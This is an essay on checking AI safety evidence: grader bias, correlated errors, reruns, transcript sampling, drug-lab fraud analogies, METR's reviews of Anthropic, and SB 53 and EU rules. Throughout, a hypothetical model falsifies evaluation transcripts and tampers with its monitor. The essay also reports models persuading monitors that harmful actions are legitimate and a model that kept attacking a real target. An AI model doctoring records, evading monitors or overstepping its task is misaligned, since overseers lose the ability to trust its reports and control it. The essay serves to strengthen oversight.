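The best current figures on self-preference come from medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 real questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written them. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so a model didn't count as biased for ranking its own answer highly if the others ranked it just as highly.

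All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading for the Hugging Face investigators, had the largest bias at 2.94 places. Claude Opus 5's was 0.97. Revealing the names reduced the average bias by only 0.09 places, so the models seem to respond to something like style. A self-preference test that only changes the name on the work would miss most of this bias.

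A safety grader usually passes or fails a run instead of ranking it, and Ansari and colleagues' results are much less consistent for scores than for rankings. Claude Opus 5 scored its own answers, out of five, almost exactly as the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but still ranked them above 94% of competing answers. The ranking bias therefore doesn't show how often Tarn 2 would wrongly pass a run. Doctors also haven't finished reviewing the answers, so nobody yet knows whose rankings were most accurate.

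Using a sibling model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. Awuni and colleagues tested four families of open models, and no judge saw its own answers, but judges still gave their own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 points more support than other families' judges did. The Qwen and Yi judges both added 7.6 points, though their support for their own families alone would suggest that only Qwen was biased. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% support, compared with 54% from other families' judges, while the Yi judge gave Yi's answers 50%, compared with 42%.

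These were 2024 models, and *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude judges of the time but not in Llama or Mistral ones. A developer therefore needs to measure the bias of the grader it uses. It can use the same comparison, having models from several families grade the same runs and checking whether Tarn 2 passes more of Tarn 3's runs than the other graders do.

### How often different models make the same mistake

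Two graders can also make the same mistake without either favouring anyone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

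More recent tests have had similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model chose the right answer.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent judges a panel is worth. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number is:

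*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391 with one another on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that number above 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while nine independent judges would almost never all be wrong together.

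The correct answer in that test was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about. So some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings, and the correlation could be lower for clear-cut misconduct. But a safety case often depends on unclear cases, such as whether disabling a monitor was routine cleanup.

For two graders, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both accept the same false claim. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, it is:

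*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose each grader wrongly passes 10% of the runs in which Tarn 3 tampers with its monitor. If their errors were independent, both would pass only 1% of those runs. Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them, which would raise the figure to 4.2% for two graders from the same family and 3.3% for two from different families. A second grader from the same family with a 5% error rate would lower it to 2.9%, so in this example a more accurate second grader helps more than one from another family.

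Those correlations come from probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and not from the models' written answers. In the same experiments, pairing probes from different families only slightly lowered the share of false claims that both probes accepted, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the share rose slightly.

A better reason to use another company's model is that it is less likely to be compromised in the same way as Tarn 2. In the earlier calculation, two passes from one source gave a likelihood ratio of 8.8, and two passes from fully independent sources gave 43. If compromises of the two sources had a correlation of 0.26, the ratio would be about 21. Nobody has measured that correlation for deliberate deception, so 21 is only an illustration. Still, it shows why a safety case shouldn't call a second model independent just because another company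 made it. The safety case should report how often the two graders made the same mistake on cases with known answers, and claim only as much independence as that supports.

When two graders disagree about a run, a person should read it. People should also read a random sample of the runs on which the graders agree, because any mistakes the graders share will be in those runs. Gorbett and colleagues add a check that needs no human labels. The developer asks each grader separately whether Tarn 3 disabled the monitor and whether it left the monitor running. If both graders answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. The check misses graders that are wrong but consistent, so it gives only a lower bound on shared errors.

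### Running the tests again

Regrading can't correct a false transcript, so the reviewer should replace it by rerunning the tests on machines and accounts that the developer's agents can't reach. The reviewer should keep everything else the same: the model version, prompts, tools, scaffold, temperature, and time and token limits. The same grader should mark both the old and new runs, because if the grader changed too, a difference in the results could come from either the rerun or the grader.

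Rerunning an evaluation with the same task-selection seed tests whether the reported result was real, while using a new seed tests whether it depended on a lucky selection of tasks. Even the same seed does not make an agent repeat itself exactly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists the model's execution, the infrastructure and the order of the tasks among the things that vary between runs.

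Agents' results vary more between runs than those of models that answer single questions, because one different step early on can change everything after it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) draws on 60,000 runs on a benchmark of programming tasks. The same system's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run a researcher reported. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

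With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two honest runs will differ by more than 4.2 points about 5% of the time, so a smaller gap between one original run and one rerun proves very little. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites Bjarnason and colleagues' estimate that detecting a difference of 2 points takes about 9 runs and detecting 1 point takes about 36, since halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

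Results on individual tasks vary more between runs than overall scores do. *WatchPoint* (2026) repeated programming tasks in an identical rerun at a temperature of zero, and the result changed between pass and fail on 11.5% of one model's 980 tasks and 12.7% of another model's 820. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one model five times on 32 scenarios. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and varied on the other 16, yet the standard deviation of its overall score was under one point out of 100.

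A reviewer should therefore look for tasks where consistent results have reversed. If Tarn 3 passed a task five times out of five in the report and fails it five times out of five in the rerun, chance is an unlikely explanation. Such a reversal is most likely on a task that Tarn 3 passes half the time, and even then the probability is only about 1 in 1,000. With 200 tasks, one reversal could still be luck, but several would be hard to explain by chance.

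When misconduct is rare, reviewers should compare counts of failures. Suppose the report gives 4 failures in 1,000 runs and the rerun finds 6 in 300. If the true rate hadn't changed and the failures were independent, at least 6 of the 10 would fall in the rerun only about 1.3% of the time. If all six came from repeats of one task, they would be closer to one discovery than six, and the reviewer should run more tasks before drawing a conclusion.

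The reviewer should decide how many reruns to do, and how large a difference from the original result would matter, before seeing any results. Otherwise, a developer that dislikes the first rerun can keep asking for another. If the difference is too large, the reviewer should first check the file hashes and settings, then have one grader mark both sets of transcripts. If the difference remains, the safety case shouldn't rely on the original figure until someone has explained the discrepancy.

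A reviewer can also restart a run from the middle. In one of Anthropic's break-ins, an internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic restarted the run from points in the transcript, and in most of the new versions the model kept attacking. The original transcript was accurate but a poor guide to what the model would usually do.

### Reading a sample of millions of transcripts

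One objection is that people can't read enough. Some agents' transcripts contain millions of tokens. Two million tokens are about 1.5 million words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute about 100 hours. At that length, the 42 transcripts needed at a 7% alteration rate would take one person about two years of full-time work. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, though many of those were presumably much shorter.

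The formula doesn't include the size of the archive, so a random sample of 299 transcripts is as informative about an archive of 481 million as about one of 100,000. Dubois and colleagues chose to check 25% of their dataset by hand, and they list the right number to check as an open question. A fixed percentage can't work at every scale, since 25% of 481 million transcripts is about 120 million.

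The length of transcripts is harder to deal with. A person can read random passages instead of whole transcripts, but a passage is much less likely than a whole transcript to contain an alteration. If 7% of transcripts contain one false entry among 1,000, only 0.007% of entries are false. A reader would have to check about 43,000 entries to be confident of finding a false one, so an AI or an ordinary program has to do that search.

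People can still test the AI's summary of what it read. The AI first gives a final verdict on every transcript. People then read a random sample of the ones it passed, perhaps using shorter runs or dividing the longest among several readers. In the archive of 10,000 transcripts, the AI flagged 40, or 0.4%. If people read a random 299 of the others and find nothing it should have flagged, the AI probably missed fewer than 100. The true rate is probably below 1.4%, so the sample would support a claim that it is under 2%. It wouldn't confirm the 0.4%, because the AI could still have missed more than two-thirds of the cases.

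Reading transcripts at random is an impractical way to find very rare events. Anthropic's four known incidents involved seven runs, and a reviewer would have to read about 167 million of the 481 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of those runs. A claim that no such event occurred therefore rests on the AI's search, and the best available test of that search is to plant cases and count how many it finds.

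## Inspectors with access to the raw records

A reviewer can read transcripts, plant test cases or rerun an evaluation only if the developer allows it. Drug regulators have stronger powers. A company that wants to sell a medicine produces most of the evidence for it, much as an AI developer does for its models. Regulators have spent half a century learning when to believe such evidence. They set rules for how laboratories keep records, and they send inspectors to compare the reports with those records.

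### The Industrial Bio-Test fraud

In the early 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. IBT ran over 35% of the toxicology tests behind the approvals of many drugs, pesticides and food additives, according to *USA Population Safety at Risk*, a history by RQA, a professional body for research quality.

In some of these tests, rats received a chemical for two years. Staff at IBT replaced dead rats with live ones without recording the change. Other rats decomposed in their cages until nobody could examine their tissues. Adrian Gross, an official from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept finding the same abbreviation in IBT's raw data and later learned that it meant "too badly decomposed", according to OnePointe Solutions' *What Are Good Laboratory Practices (GLP)?*. In a study for the chemical company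 Monsanto, some of the rats' weights were missing, and a laboratory assistant later testified that he had watched the head of the toxicology laboratory make them up "out of his head".

An AI agent does much the same thing if it keeps only the repeats of crashed runs or fills in results for unfinished ones. IBT's customers could also slant a report without changing the data. In 1975, IBT sent Monsanto a draft that described one of Monsanto's chemicals as "slightly tumorigenic". A Monsanto manager asked IBT to change this to "does not appear to be carcinogenic", and IBT did.

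In 1976, the FDA noticed inconsistent data in one of IBT's studies. This gave the agency reason to look further, but inspectors found the fabricated records only when they visited the laboratory. IBT shredded many documents in 1977, but OnePointe Solutions reports that an audit found 618 of 867 studies (71%) invalid. In 1983, a court convicted three of the people responsible, including the former head of the toxicology laboratory.

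### Good Laboratory Practice and audit trails

The FDA proposed rules for laboratories in 1976. The final version, called Good Laboratory Practice, took effect in June 1979, according to RQA. About 800 people attended three briefings in May 1979 and asked some 300 questions (FDA, 1979).

Under these rules, each safety study must have an approved written plan and one named director who is responsible for it. A quality assurance unit, whose members can't work on the study they check, inspects the work in progress and compares the final report with the raw data. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original readable and add a reason, a date and a signature. If a laboratory refuses to let inspectors in, the FDA will not consider its study.

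When laboratories moved to computers, the FDA extended the same ideas to electronic records. Its 1997 rules require an audit trail, a log in which the computer records every action that creates, changes or deletes a record, and the time of each action. New entries can't hide old ones, and the laboratory must keep the log for as long as the record and show it to inspectors. Later FDA guidance recommends that the people who administer the system not be responsible for what the records contain. Regulators summarise what they want from data as "attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate".

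Many AI evaluations would probably have trouble meeting the "attributable" criterion. If an agent works through an engineer's account, its changes are logged under the engineer's name, and nobody can later tell them apart from the engineer's own. The advice about administrators would also rule out having a model repair the recording system for tests if the model reports the results of those tests.

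Good Laboratory Practice lets an inspector reconstruct what a laboratory did, but it doesn't guarantee a good study. A laboratory can follow every rule and still use too few animals or measure the wrong thing.

### Copied blood samples

Regulators approve most generic medicines on the basis of a bioequivalence study, which compares the generic with the original drug. Typically, a few dozen healthy volunteers take both products at different times, and a laboratory measures how much of the drug is in their blood over the following hours or days. The generic usually passes if the 90% confidence intervals for the generic-to-original ratios of peak concentration and total exposure both lie between 80% and 125%.

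A dishonest laboratory can make a study pass by measuring one person's blood twice and labelling the results as two people's, or by swapping samples. Because regulators can obtain every measured concentration, they can look for this before they visit. Software compares every concentration curve with all the others and flags pairs that almost coincide or differ only by a constant factor. With 24 volunteers and two products there are 48 curves and 1,128 pairs, so a few will look alike by chance, and regulators need genuine studies for comparison. Regulators can also track the ratio of generic to original as each volunteer's results are added. If the ratio drifts towards failure and then suddenly turns back, someone may have seen the early results and adjusted the later ones.

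These patterns help a regulator decide which sites to inspect and which samples to ask about, but the inspection supplies most of the proof. CenterWatch's *EMA suspends Semler's medicines over flawed studies* reports that an FDA inspection of the Indian company Semler found that volunteers' samples had been substituted and manipulated. CPHI Online's *Europe's CHMP recommends suspension of medicines tested by Panexcell over flawed studies* reports that inspectors at another testing company, Panexcell, found exceptionally similar samples from different patients and caught staff recording the wrong temperature for the room where they processed samples. No analysis of the drug concentrations would have revealed the false temperature.

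A more recent case shows how many products can depend on one laboratory. In 2023, inspectors found irregular study data, poor documentation and inadequate computer systems at Synapse Labs in Pune, India. European regulators then reviewed more than 400 medicines that Synapse had tested, according to *CHMP confirms Suspension of Marketing Authorizations with Studies of Synapse Labs*. For most of them, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) found too little other evidence that the generic matched the original, and recommended suspending their marketing authorizations. Some companies asked for a re-examination, and the agency confirmed its recommendation in March 2024.

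The regulators did not have to show that each study was false. In the Panexcell case, the agency recommended suspending all of the medicines until the companies produced new data, even though it said there was no evidence that any of them had harmed anyone or failed to work. EMA's *Synchron Research Service* describes the same approach at a third company, where around 100 medicines lost their support and around 20 kept it because another source had adequate data.

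AI developers could adopt this rule. If Tarn 2 turned out to have altered transcripts, the developer would stop relying on anything Tarn 2 had built, graded or selected, and would keep only the claims that other evidence supported. To do that, the developer needs to know what Tarn 2 worked on and to have some evidence Tarn 2 never touched.

### What an inspector could find at an AI company

An inspector could find some faults in the invented evaluation that no transcript reveals. In 5 runs the transcript ended before Tarn 3 tampered with its monitor, but the monitor may keep its own log, and an inspector could ask why the entries stopped. An inspector could also try to switch off the monitor in one of the 40 tasks that Tarn 3 couldn't fail, and find that it was impossible.

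Outside evaluators have begun to do this kind of work. METR's *Updates* report that in March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with a Redwood Research employee, had also found a number of vulnerabilities. Like a drug inspector's examination of a laboratory's computer systems, these exercises test the equipment that produces the evidence rather than the evidence itself.

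Inspectors also find small errors. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR also pointed out that the sample was small and the answer options were coarse. A single answer rarely changes a conclusion, but a reader of the published summary could not have known that this one was missing.

### METR's reviews of the August risk report

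On October 20, METR published a more limited review of Anthropic's misalignment section. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight", and they had no access to the company's systems or raw records. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the discussions before publication changed no conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low in July 2026, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have reliably detected a higher risk.

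The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic's tests of covert capability were a poor guide to whether a model could evade its internal monitoring, partly because they did not cover a model persuading a monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. Models later did this in real incidents. The internal report also contained examples of worrying behaviour, and of how the monitoring had responded, that Anthropic had removed from the public version. After reading them, the reviewers thought that the monitoring was weaker, and the risk of sabotaged safety research higher, than the public evidence suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items.

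The redacted examples are a good argument for letting outsiders see more. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only a longer version of the same report, still written by Anthropic, but it changed their view of the monitoring. Reading the underlying transcripts, as an inspector could, might have changed it again, in either direction.

On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR had much better access for this work. It could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching them. Anthropic said it removed the material because it was confidential and could help competitors move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important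 evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, but it will tend to apply to the evidence that matters most. Details of how AI speeds up a company's research are useful to competitors for the same reason they are informative about the risk. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement if METR is independent.

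In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. It also thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, published a trial review in July of a different part of the evidence, the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February report.

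| Review | What the reviewers could use | Anthropic's rights over the text | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, July | Unredacted report, 110 extra pages and answers to over 70 questions | Veto and redaction | Agreed with Anthropic's risk ratings |
| METR, October 20 | Internal report only | Veto and redaction, neither used | Risk low, but the methods might miss a higher one |
| METR, November 5 | Internal report and extensive non-public data | Redaction of non-public information | Risk low, but a warning threshold plausibly crossed |

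Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could also request an external review of the August report, but it had not done so when thezvi wrote about the report. Such a request would at least have come from someone other than the managers whose report was under review.

### What the law requires

Drug companies can't choose whether to have inspectors. AI developers mostly still can, although two sets of rules now say something about their evidence.

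California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though they don't have to use any. An earlier version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

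SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption would probably cover the manager who signed off on Tarn 3's 0.4% failure rate, since the number came from the company's normal process. The law therefore deters developers from lying about their evidence, but does much less to make them find out whether an AI system has corrupted it.

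One provision comes closer by requiring developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state, including some in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. A model that doctored its own transcripts could fall under this, but only if it did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer would also have to notice the tampering before it could report it.

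The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further on evidence. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They agree to have qualified outside evaluators test each of their most advanced models, unless the model is no riskier than a comparable one already judged safe or they have looked for suitable evaluators and found none. They also agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models and to keep documentation of their evaluations for at least ten years. Under the AI Act, a company that gives the office incorrect or misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

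The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Requiring samples is sensible, but five is a small number. If 7% of transcripts contained a false entry, as in the Hugging Face incident, five complete transcripts would include at least one of these about 30% of the time. At a rate of 1%, they would do so only about 5% of the time. The developer also draws the samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it would learn more if it chose the random seed itself.

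Neither text explicitly requires a developer to disclose which parts of its evidence AI systems built, graded or selected. The European code calls for detailed descriptions of evaluations, which could reasonably include the fact that a model did the grading, and for safeguards against models that deceive their evaluators. But a developer could describe its tasks and scores at length without mentioning that the tested model's predecessor had repaired the software. Stating which model did which job would take little effort, and without that information an outside reader can't tell how much of the evidence was influenced by the same or related AI systems.

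State law may also change. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. But Anthropic also shared with Congress a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. The activist Nathan Calvin objects that Anthropic also wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules for models it uses internally. Amodei defends that framework as necessary for flexibility. Calvin's objection matters for evidence because SB 53 mostly holds developers to their own promises, so they can reduce what they have to prove by promising less.

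### Whether evaluators can check a company they depend on

The embedded work at Anthropic is governed by a contract, not required by law. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team access much like an employee's. 春夏冬 reports that six people received company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR can publish without approval, but Anthropic can demand the removal of certain kinds of information and has the final say on what belongs to those categories. METR may still say publicly how much access it had.

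*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published a month before those terms came out, argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money, and $10 million of its funding came through a programme originally funded by an organisation whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Above all, Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, and everyone at METR knows this.

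In August, METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can probably do without one company's goodwill or free computing, though its independence also depends on who the donors are. Six people can't watch thousands, but checking a random sample is enough, provided that they choose it themselves and Anthropic can't steer them away from the worst parts.

The concerns about social ties and revocable access are harder to answer. METR's published criticism is some evidence that it isn't simply protecting Anthropic, but each of the 2026 reviews described here agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict on risk. That may be because Anthropic was right each time. But if a dependent evaluator would endorse an unsafe company half the time, the bound calculated earlier limits the likelihood ratio of its endorsement to 2, however good its access. Its criticisms are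 stronger evidence, because an evaluator that wants to stay welcome has little reason to invent them.

Nobody has yet seen how the arrangement works when an evaluator concludes that the risk is high. A company under commercial pressure could then end the contract and look for a more agreeable reviewer. METR could still announce that it had lost access, which would warn the public, but no law would oblige the company to stop using the model.

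The argument for embedded evaluators is mostly that they are better than the alternatives available now. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything because some safety information would help attackers or competitors, so outsiders should see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Amodei compares these evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Gyges finds that comparison absurd because bank examiners have the backing of the state. But few governments have a team that could read an AI company's training records now, and waiting for one would leave the public with only the company's own account. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also accepted outside scrutiny. Along with Anthropic, they gave METR access to internal models and the models' unedited reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier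 Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

It is also hard to pay inspectors without compromising their independence. IBT was an outside laboratory, but its customers paid for its studies, and the head of its toxicology laboratory had come from Monsanto and later returned there. Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no shares in the company and doesn't depend on it financially or operationally, and says the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or a government. Neither source exists yet, so Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the area over five years. That arrangement is hard to call independent by Anthropic's own definition.

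A regulator could keep the embedded teams and change what happens if a company sends them away. Under the FDA's rule, a laboratory may refuse inspectors, but the FDA will then not consider its study. If a government applied the same rule to safety cases, a developer that ended an evaluator's access could not use any evidence the evaluator had not yet checked. An evaluator with bad news would then have less reason to soften it.
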